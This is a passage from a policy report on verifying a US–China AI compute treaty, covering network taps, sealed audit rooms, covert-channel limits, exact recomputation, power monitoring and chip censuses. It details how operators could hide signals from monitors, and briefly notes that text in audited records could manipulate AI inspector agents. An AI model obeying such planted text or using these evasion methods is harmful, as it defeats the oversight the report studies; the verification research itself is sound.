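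The two camps are partly judging chips by different standards. Governments routinely use chips that nobody has proved safe. According to the chip-technology company Rambus, the NSA released two reports on deliberate threats to custom chips in August 2026, one of which was the first of three planned reports on graded levels of assurance. If the American military works with levels of assurance, Beijing need not demand absolute proof either. It could ask whether the risk of discovery would be high enough to deter Washington from an attack. Cankaya accepts this reasoning for cheating on the agreement itself: detection deters when its probability, multiplied by the harm from exposure, exceeds the expected gain. In a war, though, Washington might accept that harm.

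Cankaya has the stronger case for complete accelerators. Washington is unlikely to disclose the designs, the chips are too complicated to understand fully from the outside, and replacements would take years. A small device that only compares fingerprints is a better candidate for joint design, supervised production and destructive sampling. After a few years of work, Beijing could reasonably trust that device and still refuse to rely on the Nvidia chip beside it.

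## Monitoring that needs no jointly trusted chip

Two governments could also monitor AI without any chip that both trust. Cankaya's working draft describes a scheme where each government relies only on computers it supplied itself. Simple optical parts would let each side check everything the other's computers send out. The AI accelerators could then come from Nvidia, Huawei or any other maker, because nobody would have to trust the data they report.

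The example below is a data centre in China, so China is the prover and the United States is the verifier. In an American data centre the roles would reverse, and Beijing would rely on its own monitors instead of signed reports from Nvidia chips. Washington therefore could not deceive Beijing by having Nvidia sign false reports.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a model in the data centre to summarise a contract. The request arrives through an optical fibre, the accelerators compute a reply, and the reply leaves the same way. An American network tap on the fibre copies the traffic in both directions and computes a hash of each group of packets, the small pieces of data that networks send. The tap doesn't need to identify where a request begins or ends.

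The tap sends out only these hashes, which serve as commitments. A passive optical splitter divides the outgoing light into two identical copies, one for the American side and one for the Chinese operator. The operator, who already has the traffic, recomputes every hash and would notice a single extra bit. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could hide a message. Both governments record the arrival times themselves. China keeps the readable traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and a log of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

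Later, the United States picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link into a sealed audit room inside the Chinese data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one each for China, the United States and a third party. The operator supplies the traffic behind the chosen hashes, along with the model and the settings under which it ran. Each set of computers then does three things:

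1. It hashes the traffic again and compares the result with the original commitment.
2. It runs the model again on the same request and compares the reply with the recorded one.
3. It checks whether the work obeyed the agreement, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.

If all the sets agree, the verdict leaves through another split fibre, so both governments receive the same message. When the audit finds nothing wrong, that message may contain only the hashes the audit covered. China can't rewrite a record after learning which ones the Americans have chosen, because the Americans already hold the commitments.

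China fails the audit outright if it can't produce traffic that matches a hash. If a rerun gives a different reply, the cause could be either a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers give different results from one another, no verdict leaves the room. The last two cases lead to an investigation under rules the governments would have to agree on in advance.

### Glass that both sides can inspect

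Both governments do have to trust the splitters and the one-way links. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together so that light passes from one into the other. It has no transistors, memory or power supply, so it can't store data or be triggered by a secret signal. A technician can examine it under a microscope, whereas an H100 can't be examined so simply. Inspectors can also swap a splitter for a spare without warning and take the original to a laboratory.

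A one-way link has a laser but no light detector at the sending end, and a detector but no laser at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them blocks light travelling backwards. The operator can add splitters on either side of the isolator and watch for light going the wrong way.

The electronics at the ends of the fibre are harder to trust. An American transmitter could hide a message in slight changes of wavelength or timing, which the Chinese operator wouldn't notice when reading the light as ordinary zeros and ones. Cankaya proposes that a Chinese device convert the light into electrical bits and send them on with a new laser, at times China chooses, so that only the bits get through. Washington might then suspect the Chinese device of altering the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of its output to the American side for comparison.

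### Limiting hidden signals

The Chinese operator might also try to run forbidden work and smuggle out the results inside permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device to make this difficult. Every packet carries some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and a series of them can spell out a message. The gateway replaces these numbers with random ones that the two governments generate jointly, using the commit-and-reveal method described earlier for choosing sample chips, so neither government can pick them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.

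The operator could still do some signalling, for example by faking a hardware failure to break off a reply at a chosen point. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators has about 96 genuine failures a day, enough to hide roughly 1,000 bits. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) gives a rough figure of 100 bits a second for everything that might still get through a defended boundary, and says the figure needs testing against real traffic.

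At 100 bits a second, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take about 2,500 years, but sending a page of text would take four minutes. A gateway that limited outgoing data to that rate would protect well against the export of a secretly trained model, but poorly against someone who wanted a short answer to a forbidden question.

Beijing would also care who controls the gateway, because all traffic passes through it and whoever controls it can cut the data centre off from its users without touching a chip. China should therefore insist on building the part that forwards traffic and limit American equipment to monitoring that traffic through splitters. The design seems to allow this, because both sides can check the forwarded packets against the agreed random numbers. Washington would then need a defence against messages that the Chinese equipment might hide in the light signal.

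### What a clean set of audits proves

The sampling formula used earlier for opened chips also applies to audits of recorded work. If *n* random audits are all clean, and an audit always recognises a violation when it draws one, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the share of work breaking the rules is below about

*3/n*.

A hundred clean audits therefore limit violations to about 3% of the work, and 10,000 limit them to 0.03%. The formula doesn't depend on the data centre's size, so a larger site needs no more audits to reach the same percentage.

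But a small percentage of a large data centre is still a lot of computing. In a centre with 100,000 accelerators, 0.03% equals the full-time work of 30. That would be negligible under a training cap of 10²⁶ operations, because at the speed assumed earlier, 30 accelerators perform about 4 × 10²³ operations in a year, less than half a percent of the cap. A training run that reached the cap would take up nearly 8% of the centre's annual work, so fewer than 40 random audits would have a 95% chance of sampling part of it.

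Thirty accelerators matter much more if the agreement bans certain uses. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a Hopper chip can generate 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, which comes to about five billion tokens a day for 30 chips. The violations also need not be spread evenly over a year. The same 0.03% could be 2.6 hours of forbidden work by the whole data centre.

This limit holds only if the prover cannot predict the sample, each record represents about the same amount of computing, and every mismatch counts as a failure. If the forbidden records each represented ten times as much computing as the average, the limit would be about 300 accelerators' work instead of 30. If the governments dismiss one mismatch in 10,000 as a technical fault, the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.047%.

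If auditors recognise only half the violations they sample, the limit doubles. Checking whether a hash matches is mechanical, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone design a weapon takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI "inspector agents" to screen the records, but warns that text in the records could manipulate the agents.

Above all, the records must contain all the work. A hidden computation that sends nothing through the tap leaves no hash to draw, so no number of audits would reveal it. Cankaya therefore proposes optional checks on the machines themselves. In one, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and times its answers to questions about that data. Prompt, correct answers suggest the memory has no room left for a hidden model. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Cankaya knows of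 no demonstration that such timing, measured over a network, can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

### What China would reveal, and to whom

Cankaya's scheme keeps the readable data inside the Chinese site, but American equipment there would process some of it.

| What China provides | Who or what receives it | What Washington could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of all traffic | US government | Roughly how busy the link is |
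| General labels for the hashes, if China offers them | US government | What kind of work ran at a given time |
| Sampled requests and replies, the model's weights and its settings | All computers in the audit room, including the American set | Nothing, if the room is properly sealed |
| The verdict | Both governments | Whether the sampled work complied, and which hashes were suspect |
| Notice of a fault in the audit room | Both governments | A few bits, if the American computers fail on purpose |
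| Access to the building and its cables | Inspectors and guards | The site's layout and approximate size |

An analyst who can't reverse a hash can still guess a short text, hash the guess and see whether the two hashes match. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the analyst could easily try every token. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens together or computing each hash over about 100 packets, which leaves too many possibilities to try.

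The leak through deliberate faults is harder to close. The American computers in the audit room work on unencrypted Chinese data, so Beijing has to assume that they are designed to leak some of it. They can't add anything to the verdict, because the Chinese computers would produce a different result and block it. But they can deliberately give a wrong answer, and people outside will learn that the audit failed. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and proposes an agreed limit on faults. If the limit were one a month, stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take about 21 years.

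This count may be too low, because the Americans could also learn from *which* audit failed. One deliberate failure among 1,000 audits can convey about ten bits, and at that rate leaking the same key would take about two years. Combining many audits into one verdict at a fixed hour would leave fewer moments at which to signal. Even a single bit could be valuable if the American computers caused a failure only when they found military work.

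Beijing would replace a suspect Nvidia feature with American computers designed to read samples of its data. China would control the building and the cables leaving the room, which would protect it much better than it is now protected against a function hidden in a chip. Beijing might still refuse to put its most secret models in such a room.

### Two other routes to a bare verdict

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove American computers from the audit room. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. China could prove that a committed model turned a committed request into a committed reply, and the United States could check the proof without seeing the model, the request or the reply. The network taps would still have to supply the commitments.

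These proofs work, but they are slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes well under a second. Proving only a random sample of requests makes the delay more tolerable. A hundred A100s could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, and by Cankaya's calculation a day without a failure would limit violations to 0.028% of requests. Those hundred chips would make up 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000 accelerators.

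Cankaya expects each proof to cost about ten times as much for a model a hundred times larger, extrapolating from measurements on smaller models. Another obstacle is that zkLLM requires the verifier to know the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which AI companies often keep secret. It also proves a whole-number approximation of the calculation, so its result may differ slightly from what the accelerator produced. Reproducing the accelerator's exact rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. The method is a promising replacement for the audit room in a later stage of an agreement, but today's systems are not ready.

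*Confidential computing*, the secure mode that Nvidia already sells, is a much more mature product. An inspection program could run inside a protected chip, read China's records and release only a verdict. In one such protocol, *Agentic Witnessing*, an AI auditor reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

The weakness of confidential computing for a treaty is that both sides must trust the chip and its maker's keys. If Nvidia helped Washington, the protected chip might leak the records or forge the verdict. A state with physical access to the chip could also attack it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from the protected modes of Intel and AMD server processors, and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine Nvidia's attestation. Confidential computing is ready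 for customers who trust both the vendor and the site where the chip runs, but Beijing and Washington would each distrust at least one.

### Recomputing a reply exactly

The audit room depends on getting the same reply when a request is run again. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). An accelerator adds millions of numbers in parallel, and different chips or software may group them differently, so the same model can produce slightly different numbers from the same request.

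If auditors accept small differences, a cheating operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that the best tolerant checks still let an operator hide about 0.1 bits per token. At full capacity, 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. In that worst case, the gateway's other defences would be almost pointless.

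The variation is largely predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran standard software on several types of Nvidia accelerator. Results matched to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of requests processed together all stayed the same. The number of requests changes from moment to moment, but the operator can record it as one extra number for each pass through the model. The only random results came from certain routines for compressed models, which add partial results in whatever order they finish.

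Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia accelerators on an ordinary processor, so an auditor doesn't need to own the same chip. Reproducing the rounding of a Chinese accelerator is a separate problem. The tests mostly covered individual parts of a four-billion-parameter model, plus one complete pass through it. The most advanced models are far larger, and the program is not yet fast enough for heavy use. Exact recomputation therefore looks achievable for many declared replies if the operator keeps complete records and avoids the random routines.

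### Training runs and traffic inside the data centre

Training is harder to audit than inference. A tap at the edge of the data centre records the data going in and the finished model coming out, but not the weeks of computation in between. The operator could commit to intermediate versions of the model, and the audit room could then repeat a random stretch between two of them. But if one training step took ten seconds on 100,000 accelerators, a rack of 72 similar accelerators would need almost four hours to repeat it, and might not be able to hold the data. Auditors could check part of a step instead, but the operator would have to record the results that connect the parts. Cankaya's successful tests of exact recomputation covered only inference.

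The verifier could place more taps inside the building. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's price, and tapping the optical links between accelerators would cost 0.2–1.5%. The links between accelerators carry so much data that taps could record only random samples of it. A tap also misses traffic that stays within the group of chips behind it. Some groups of Google's accelerators contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole training run could finish without its internal traffic crossing a tap between groups.

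Copper wiring is an even greater difficulty. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 accelerators with copper cables, and a glass splitter can't copy an electrical signal. Tapping these cables would require modified switches or signal boosters, with a delay of at least a year. The companies that make those parts would have to cooperate, so the scheme would again depend partly on vendors for traffic inside the newest racks.

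A power meter may be a better way to find hidden training. The chips in a large training run usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect this pattern even when the operator hides training among declared inference. Most hidden runs in its test were caught within a day. The most successful evasion method went undetected for a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more computing to train the model equally well. On the same chips, a 29-day run would take 56 days, leaving almost twice as long to detect it.

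Another paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200. Measurements on one chip are weak evidence about a building with 100,000, but they begin to test the idea on real hardware. Power readings can't show which model a data centre runs or for what purpose. They also reveal much less than an audit of requests and replies. Cankaya wants evidence about every computation and doubts that totals would catch covert work. For a simple training cap, however, Beijing could reasonably offer power readings and chip counts first and refuse to let American computers read its traffic.

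### Costs, guards and the state of the technology

The taps at the edge are cheap. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 accelerators would need 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and about 300 optical transmitters and receivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimates xAI paid for its Colossus 1 data centre. The estimate allows for a hundred times as much traffic as the model's replies alone would create, because the real mix of traffic is uncertain.

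It covers only materials, so the audit rooms, guards, engineering and storage would cost extra. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that drives to store a year's outgoing traffic from 100,000 accelerators would cost about €22.5 million. That figure is deliberately high because it assumes no compression, but it is still less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Securing the site may be a bigger obstacle than money. The scheme fails if the operator can connect a secret cable, tamper with a tap or send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the cables, the outer perimeter, everyone who enters the data centre, and any radio or sound emissions. The verifier would install some of the sensors, which could send nothing out except an alarm. Even without having to trust each other's chips, both sides would need to trust the walls, the cables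 and a mixed team of guards.

Beijing might accept this in a commercial data centre, but would be much more reluctant where the building also serves the armed forces. The audit room would need the tightest security, because American computers there could do serious damage by leaking only a few bits. Cankaya thinks the room could be as small as three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than the rest of the site. Putting an audit room in every data centre would create more places where secrets could leak, while sharing one between several centres would mean moving confidential data out of the buildings. Cankaya hasn't settled which is better, or how to install and power the equipment safely.

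Most of the components exist already. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 programmable devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from links carrying 100 gigabits a second. But the complete system exists only in research plans. By April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had only simulated their gateway in software. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a 100-gigabit link. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Specialists would then have to attack it, and Cankaya concedes that the draft's account of possible attacks is underdeveloped.

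Beijing would also want its own specialists to do this. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that a Berkeley workshop of about 40 people found that China had almost no researchers working on AI treaty verification. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American institute's design until Chinese engineers have tried to break it, however few American chips it uses. A joint trial on a single server would be a cheap way to start, and it could include a small tap and audit room without exposing a real data centre.

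### What is left for vendor-built features

A government that distrusts Nvidia's accelerators could still use them to help with the recomputation. Cankaya would pair each powerful but untrusted accelerator with a simple controller built by the government that relies on the result. The controller gives the accelerator the recorded request but withholds the recorded reply, so the accelerator can't simply repeat it. The controller itself then compares the accelerator's reply with the recorded one.

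This protection can fail when Beijing uses Nvidia chips to audit an American data centre. An American operator could hide the false reply inside the request, and a rigged chip could find it. Beijing could reduce the risk by repeating some audits on ordinary processors with Cankaya's program, or on its own accelerators if they can reproduce the rounding.

Attestation could serve as supplementary evidence. If an Nvidia chip's signed report agrees with the network records, a verifier that trusts Nvidia gains some confidence. Beijing can safely ignore the report, because its own taps and computers have already checked the work. A report that contradicts the records might justify extra audits, but it should not by itself count as a violation. Otherwise Nvidia could create false alarms by withdrawing its reference values.

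Negotiators could test whether a vendor-built feature is supplementary by switching it off during a trial. If it is, auditors should reach the same conclusions and the chips should keep working. A feature that passes could stay on in commercial data centres and off in sensitive ones without changing what either government can prove.

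## Equal treatment of Chinese-made chips

A network tap works the same way regardless of who made the accelerators behind it, so a scheme built on taps could cover Huawei's chips as easily as Nvidia's. Verification features built into the chips depend on each vendor adding them, and so far the pressure to do so has come from Washington and applied to American products. Beijing would call a treaty that relied on such features unequal. Washington should dislike it too, because it would miss the Chinese chips that now provide about half the AI computing power inside China.

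### Three kinds of reciprocity

"Equal treatment" could mean three things. *Equal features* means that American and Chinese chips carry the same verification function. *Equal rules* means that every data centre above a certain size faces the same limits and inspections, whatever chips it uses. *Equal exposure* means that each country would lose about as much as the other if its rival abused the system.

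Giving Chinese-made chips the same features as American ones would not make the two countries equally exposed. Suppose an American data centre has 100,000 accelerators, all made by American companies, while a Chinese one has 50,000 from Nvidia and 50,000 from Huawei. Every chip signs reports on its work, and each maker keeps the key to its own firmware. If both governments secretly enlisted their own companies, Washington could stop 50,000 accelerators in China, while Beijing could stop none in the United States. Washington could also forge every report from the American data centre, but Beijing could forge only the reports from the Huawei chips in the Chinese one.

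This is close to the actual situation, because American data centres hardly use Chinese accelerators. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate US export controls.

Equal rules are fairer, but they need a common unit for comparing chips. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the country's total stock of accelerators. Its unit counts imply that Huawei's Ascend 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100, the older 910B 0.34 and Nvidia's H20 0.15. A rule for all sites with more than 10,000 accelerators would treat H20s and H100s alike, although the same number of H20s would need more than six times as long for the same training run.

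The conversion is misleading for other work. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference (running finished models), which depends heavily on memory. Limits on training and on inference would need different conversion rates, and each government would prefer the rate that assigned its own chips the least computing power.

China also has more to fear than the United States from a foreign vendor switching off its chips. The United States would have more sites open to inspection, because it has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. No formula can weigh a shutdown against a leak, so negotiators would do better to reduce each danger separately than to balance them.

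### What China's data centres run on

The figures below are ChinaTalk's estimates of the chips physically in China, mostly as of the end of 2025. The shares are calculated from its central estimates.

| Origin of the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese makers | 904,000, including 701,000 from Huawei | 560,000–1.1 million | 50% (Huawei 39%) |
| Foreign makers, bought legally (about 95% Nvidia) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 25% |
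| Smuggled, mostly Nvidia | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 25% |

Chinese companies rent roughly another million H100-equivalents abroad (range: 600,000 to 1.8 million). ChinaTalk is confident of its overall total only to within a factor of ten.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about the chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the smuggled total using indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal supply chains, along with evidence about the Chinese dealers who resell them. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If that range replaced ChinaTalk's figure in the table, the Chinese-made share would be 55% at the low end of the range and 30% at the high end.

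Sales figures for 2026 disagree even more. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia made 34% of the accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year and Huawei 28%, followed by Alibaba's T-Head with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3% (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). For the whole year, the brokerage Bernstein projects about 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia (Park, *The Great Decoupling*). IDC counts units regardless of how powerful each chip is, and it did not say whether its Nvidia figure includes smuggled products. Both sets of figures cover new sales, where shares change faster than they do among chips already in use.

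### What a scheme for American chips would miss

A scheme confined to American chips would burden the Chinese companies that bought from Nvidia. They would have to accept American firmware and perhaps explain how they got their chips, while a competitor using Huawei's Ascend chips would report nothing. Washington may well care more about that competitor. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supply 95% of the non-GPU accelerators in China, and IDC lists government agencies and telecoms companies among the buyers.

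One of these sites could reach the 10²⁶-operation cap by itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, all from Ascend chips. At the speed assumed earlier for an accelerator, it could reach the cap in about 36 days. Ascends may fall well short of their rated speed in practice, but even at half the assumed speed the run would take less than three months.

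Chinese developers have begun to use Huawei's Ascend chips for their leading models. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for the chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training was done on them. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" covers both the expensive first stage and much lighter work afterwards, and that Huawei did not specify which stage used its hardware. The report is therefore weak evidence that Ascends can handle a whole frontier training run, but a treaty meant to last for years could not safely assume that they never will.

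A scheme built around Nvidia's features would also miss many American chips. Google owns computing power equivalent to about five million H100s, nearly four million of it from its own TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This is more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all the computing power China can use, including what it rents. Beijing could demand that the scheme cover TPUs for the same reason Washington would want it to cover Ascends.

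### What a mirrored scheme would require

To mirror Nvidia's attestation, Huawei would have to give each chip a protected identity key, publish reference values for its firmware and let outsiders check the signatures. Other makers would have to do the same, and IDC tracks ten in China besides Huawei. New chips could include all this from the start. The roughly 1.25 million Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be harder to adapt, because a firmware update cannot add a protected key to a chip that has no secure place to store one.

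Washington would trust reports signed by Huawei no more than Beijing trusts reports signed by Nvidia, because each government could press its own company to sign false ones. Requiring the same attestation from both countries' chips would formally treat them equally, but both sets of reports would be doubtful evidence. They could still help auditors decide where to look.

Swapping the physical protection is more promising. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and build the sealed enclosures that hold the other bloc's accelerators. Engineers on each side would then have a strong reason to make their enclosures hard to open unnoticed, because they would be guarding the other side's chips. The enclosures should only record tampering, because if they could also destroy the chip inside, as some flexHEG designs would, each side could use them to damage the other's data centres.

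The two sides would also have to swap monitors, with Chinese-made taps in American data centres and American-made taps in Chinese ones. Each would then need to rerun work that the other had done on unfamiliar chips.

### Rerunning an Nvidia computation on an Ascend

Reproducing a recorded result to the last digit is harder on another make of chip, which may add numbers in a different order. A processor that keeps three significant digits gets 1.00 if it adds 0.004 to 1.00 twice, but 1.01 if it adds the two 0.004s together first. Over billions of additions, such differences can change the next word a model produces.

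Nvidia does not document all of these choices. In *Numerical Behavior of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Fasi, Higham and colleagues (2021) had to work out the order of additions and the rounding method by feeding carefully chosen numbers to three generations of Nvidia chips. Huawei's chips have different circuits and use Huawei's own software, CANN, instead of Nvidia's CUDA. Huawei is reportedly developing a translator to run CUDA programs on its Ascend chips, but a translated program may run correctly and still give results that differ in the last digits from those on Nvidia chips. Some data centres also run models in an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910C does not support directly and would have to emulate.

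In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) came close to getting identical training results from different chips by a single maker. They trained models in higher precision than the result required and rounded the intermediate values. When a value was so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the trainer recorded the direction and the auditor rounded the same way. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

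Those models are tiny by current standards, and the extra precision takes much more computing time on accelerators designed for low-precision arithmetic. No comparable result for Nvidia and Ascend chips appears to be public. The experiment does suggest that engineers can manage rounding if the prover cooperates and keeps good records.

Auditors could instead accept small differences. Their check would probably still expose a completely different model, but the operator would have some room to hide data in the digits. Auditors could also simulate the foreign chip on an ordinary processor, as Cankaya's program already does for four Nvidia accelerators. An Ascend version would need either Huawei's specifications or tests like those of Fasi and colleagues, who designed theirs so that others could adapt them to other makers' chips.

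The quickest solution is for the auditing government to rerun the computation on the same make of chip, controlled by a simple device it built itself. Beijing has plenty of Nvidia chips for auditing American work. Washington would have to obtain Ascends, and its auditors would need an exemption from US guidance against using them. For now, China is therefore better placed to check American computations than the US is to check Chinese ones. Washington created this imbalance and could correct it at little expense.

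### Counting chips that someone may have hidden

All these checks apply to declared sites. To learn whether a country has declared everything, the verifier needs a second chip count to compare with the declaration. In principle, the number of chips in a country equals the number it has made and imported, minus the number it has exported and scrapped. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than search for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and a training run can be spread over many small sites.

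Experts do not agree even on how many Ascend chips Huawei could make in 2025. Rhodium Group reports that US government sources put capacity at 200,000, while other projections were 700,000 or more. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 805,000. The figures differ partly because estimates of what Chinese factories can make exclude the processor dies that two Chinese firms acting for Huawei had obtained from Taiwan's TSMC.

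That history gives Washington reason to disbelieve a Chinese declaration, and so do trade records. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China's AI computing as lower bounds because so much is opaque.

Beijing could be just as sceptical of the American count, which would come mainly from American companies and the US government, the parties it suspects of tampering with the chips. Google both designs and uses its TPUs, so there may be no sales record to compare with its own figures. Aarne and Petrie expect a census to cover the great majority of chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own them. They also acknowledge that governments could make companies falsify their records, and that it would be very hard to prove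 conclusively that no secret government data centre exists.

Some chips, such as the H200s held in Hong Kong, would be hard to assign to either country. Financial Express puts their number at about 600,000, equivalent to a third of ChinaTalk's total for chips in China. A Chinese company that declared the serial numbers of smuggled chips would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. Unless Washington agreed not to use declarations in export-control cases, companies would have a strong reason to omit those chips, and Beijing might unknowingly submit a false total.

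A small undeclared share of chips could be enough to cheat. Epoch AI's range for smuggling spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that difference, or 13,000 H100-equivalents, could reach 10²⁶ operations in a little over seven months. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, a site housing them would draw about 27 megawatts, or less with efficient Nvidia chips. Epoch AI could estimate Horinger's size from satellite images and its cooling equipment partly because its location was known. A converted factory drawing a sixth as much power would be much easier to overlook.

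Errors in the count also matter more as the limits get tighter. If both countries agreed to shut down 90% of their chips, and one had hidden a stock equal to 5% of its declared total, it would keep 15% of that total instead of 10%, giving it 50% more computing power than the agreement allowed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes very strict rules that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At the speed used in this report, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would each look for violations independently, using supply records, power data, whistleblowers and *challenge inspections*, which are visits to suspected sites that have not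 been declared.

Independent records can reduce the uncertainty further. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside an accelerator's processor, as the main limit on Huawei's output. If inspectors knew how much of it Huawei had obtained, they could calculate the maximum number of accelerators it could have built, although stockpiled and smuggled memory would make that figure less certain. They could also check the register against chips found by other means. If intelligence agencies found 200 accelerators in China and 20 were missing from the register, a first estimate would be that 10% of the stock was undeclared. That estimate would be too low if undeclared chips were harder to find than declared ones.

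### Missile factories in Votkinsk and Utah

Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted equally intrusive inspections, although only the United States had an obvious need for them. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25. The Votkinsk plant, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and continued to assemble the SS-25. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20, so Washington wanted inspectors at the factory gates.

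The United States had no plant with the same ambiguity, so the negotiators agreed that if one country had no such plant, the other could watch a former missile factory instead. Soviet inspectors went to the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. They were unlikely to find anything there, but their presence meant that both countries had the other's inspectors living beside one of their arms factories.

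Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for 13 years. The inspectors watched the exits and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned item, but had no right to roam the workshops. At Votkinsk, the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which imaged part of a missile inside its canister. The host could examine the inspectors' equipment to confirm that it did only what was declared. In March 1990, Soviet managers shipped missiles before the two governments had agreed on how to use the scanner, and Washington protested. The governments resolved the dispute, and the monitoring ran its full term until 2001.

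A later treaty, START, kept Americans at Votkinsk until 2009. By then Russia had no equivalent post in the United States and objected to the imbalance. The next treaty, New START, dropped permanent factory monitoring. Formal equality evidently mattered to Moscow, even though it had learned little from its post in Utah.

Chip production is similarly ambiguous. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes both Ascends and smartphone processors with its 7-nanometre-class processes. Counting the silicon wafers entering its factory would therefore not reveal how many accelerators come out. Inspectors would learn more at the plants that join the processor to its memory, where an accelerator is easy to tell from a phone chip. Most American accelerators go through this step in Taiwan, so Washington might have to offer a less informative plant on its own soil, much as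 it did with Magna.

Accelerators are smaller and more numerous than missiles, which weakens the comparison. Moving a missile takes a railway wagon or a very large lorry, but a person can carry an accelerator out in a bag. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, or more than 3,000 a day. Inspectors would therefore have to search people and parcels and rely on automatic counting, which is more intrusive than anything done at Votkinsk.

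### Chinese equipment in American data centres

Washington would find Chinese monitors harder to accept than Soviet inspectors outside a rocket plant. It has spent years removing Huawei equipment from telephone networks, and Rhodium Group mentioned rumours in mid-2025 that the Commerce Department was preparing to investigate Chinese suppliers in data centres. Officials would fear that a Chinese tap might copy model weights or customers' messages, interfere with traffic, or give Beijing a map of the site to use in a later attack. Data centre owners such as Microsoft and Google would worry about trade secrets and about losing customers who did not want a Chinese device near their data. Private ownership would not rule out inspections, since Hercules, which owned the rocket plant, was also a private company, but Congress would probably have to pass a law to give inspectors access.

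The best reply is that the American operator hosting the monitor could check everything it sends, because the splitters described earlier would give the operator a copy. If the monitor also received its data through a one-way link, it could not change the traffic or switch off a chip. Washington would then have to trust the glass splitters, the one-way link and its own computers, but not the Chinese company that made the monitor.

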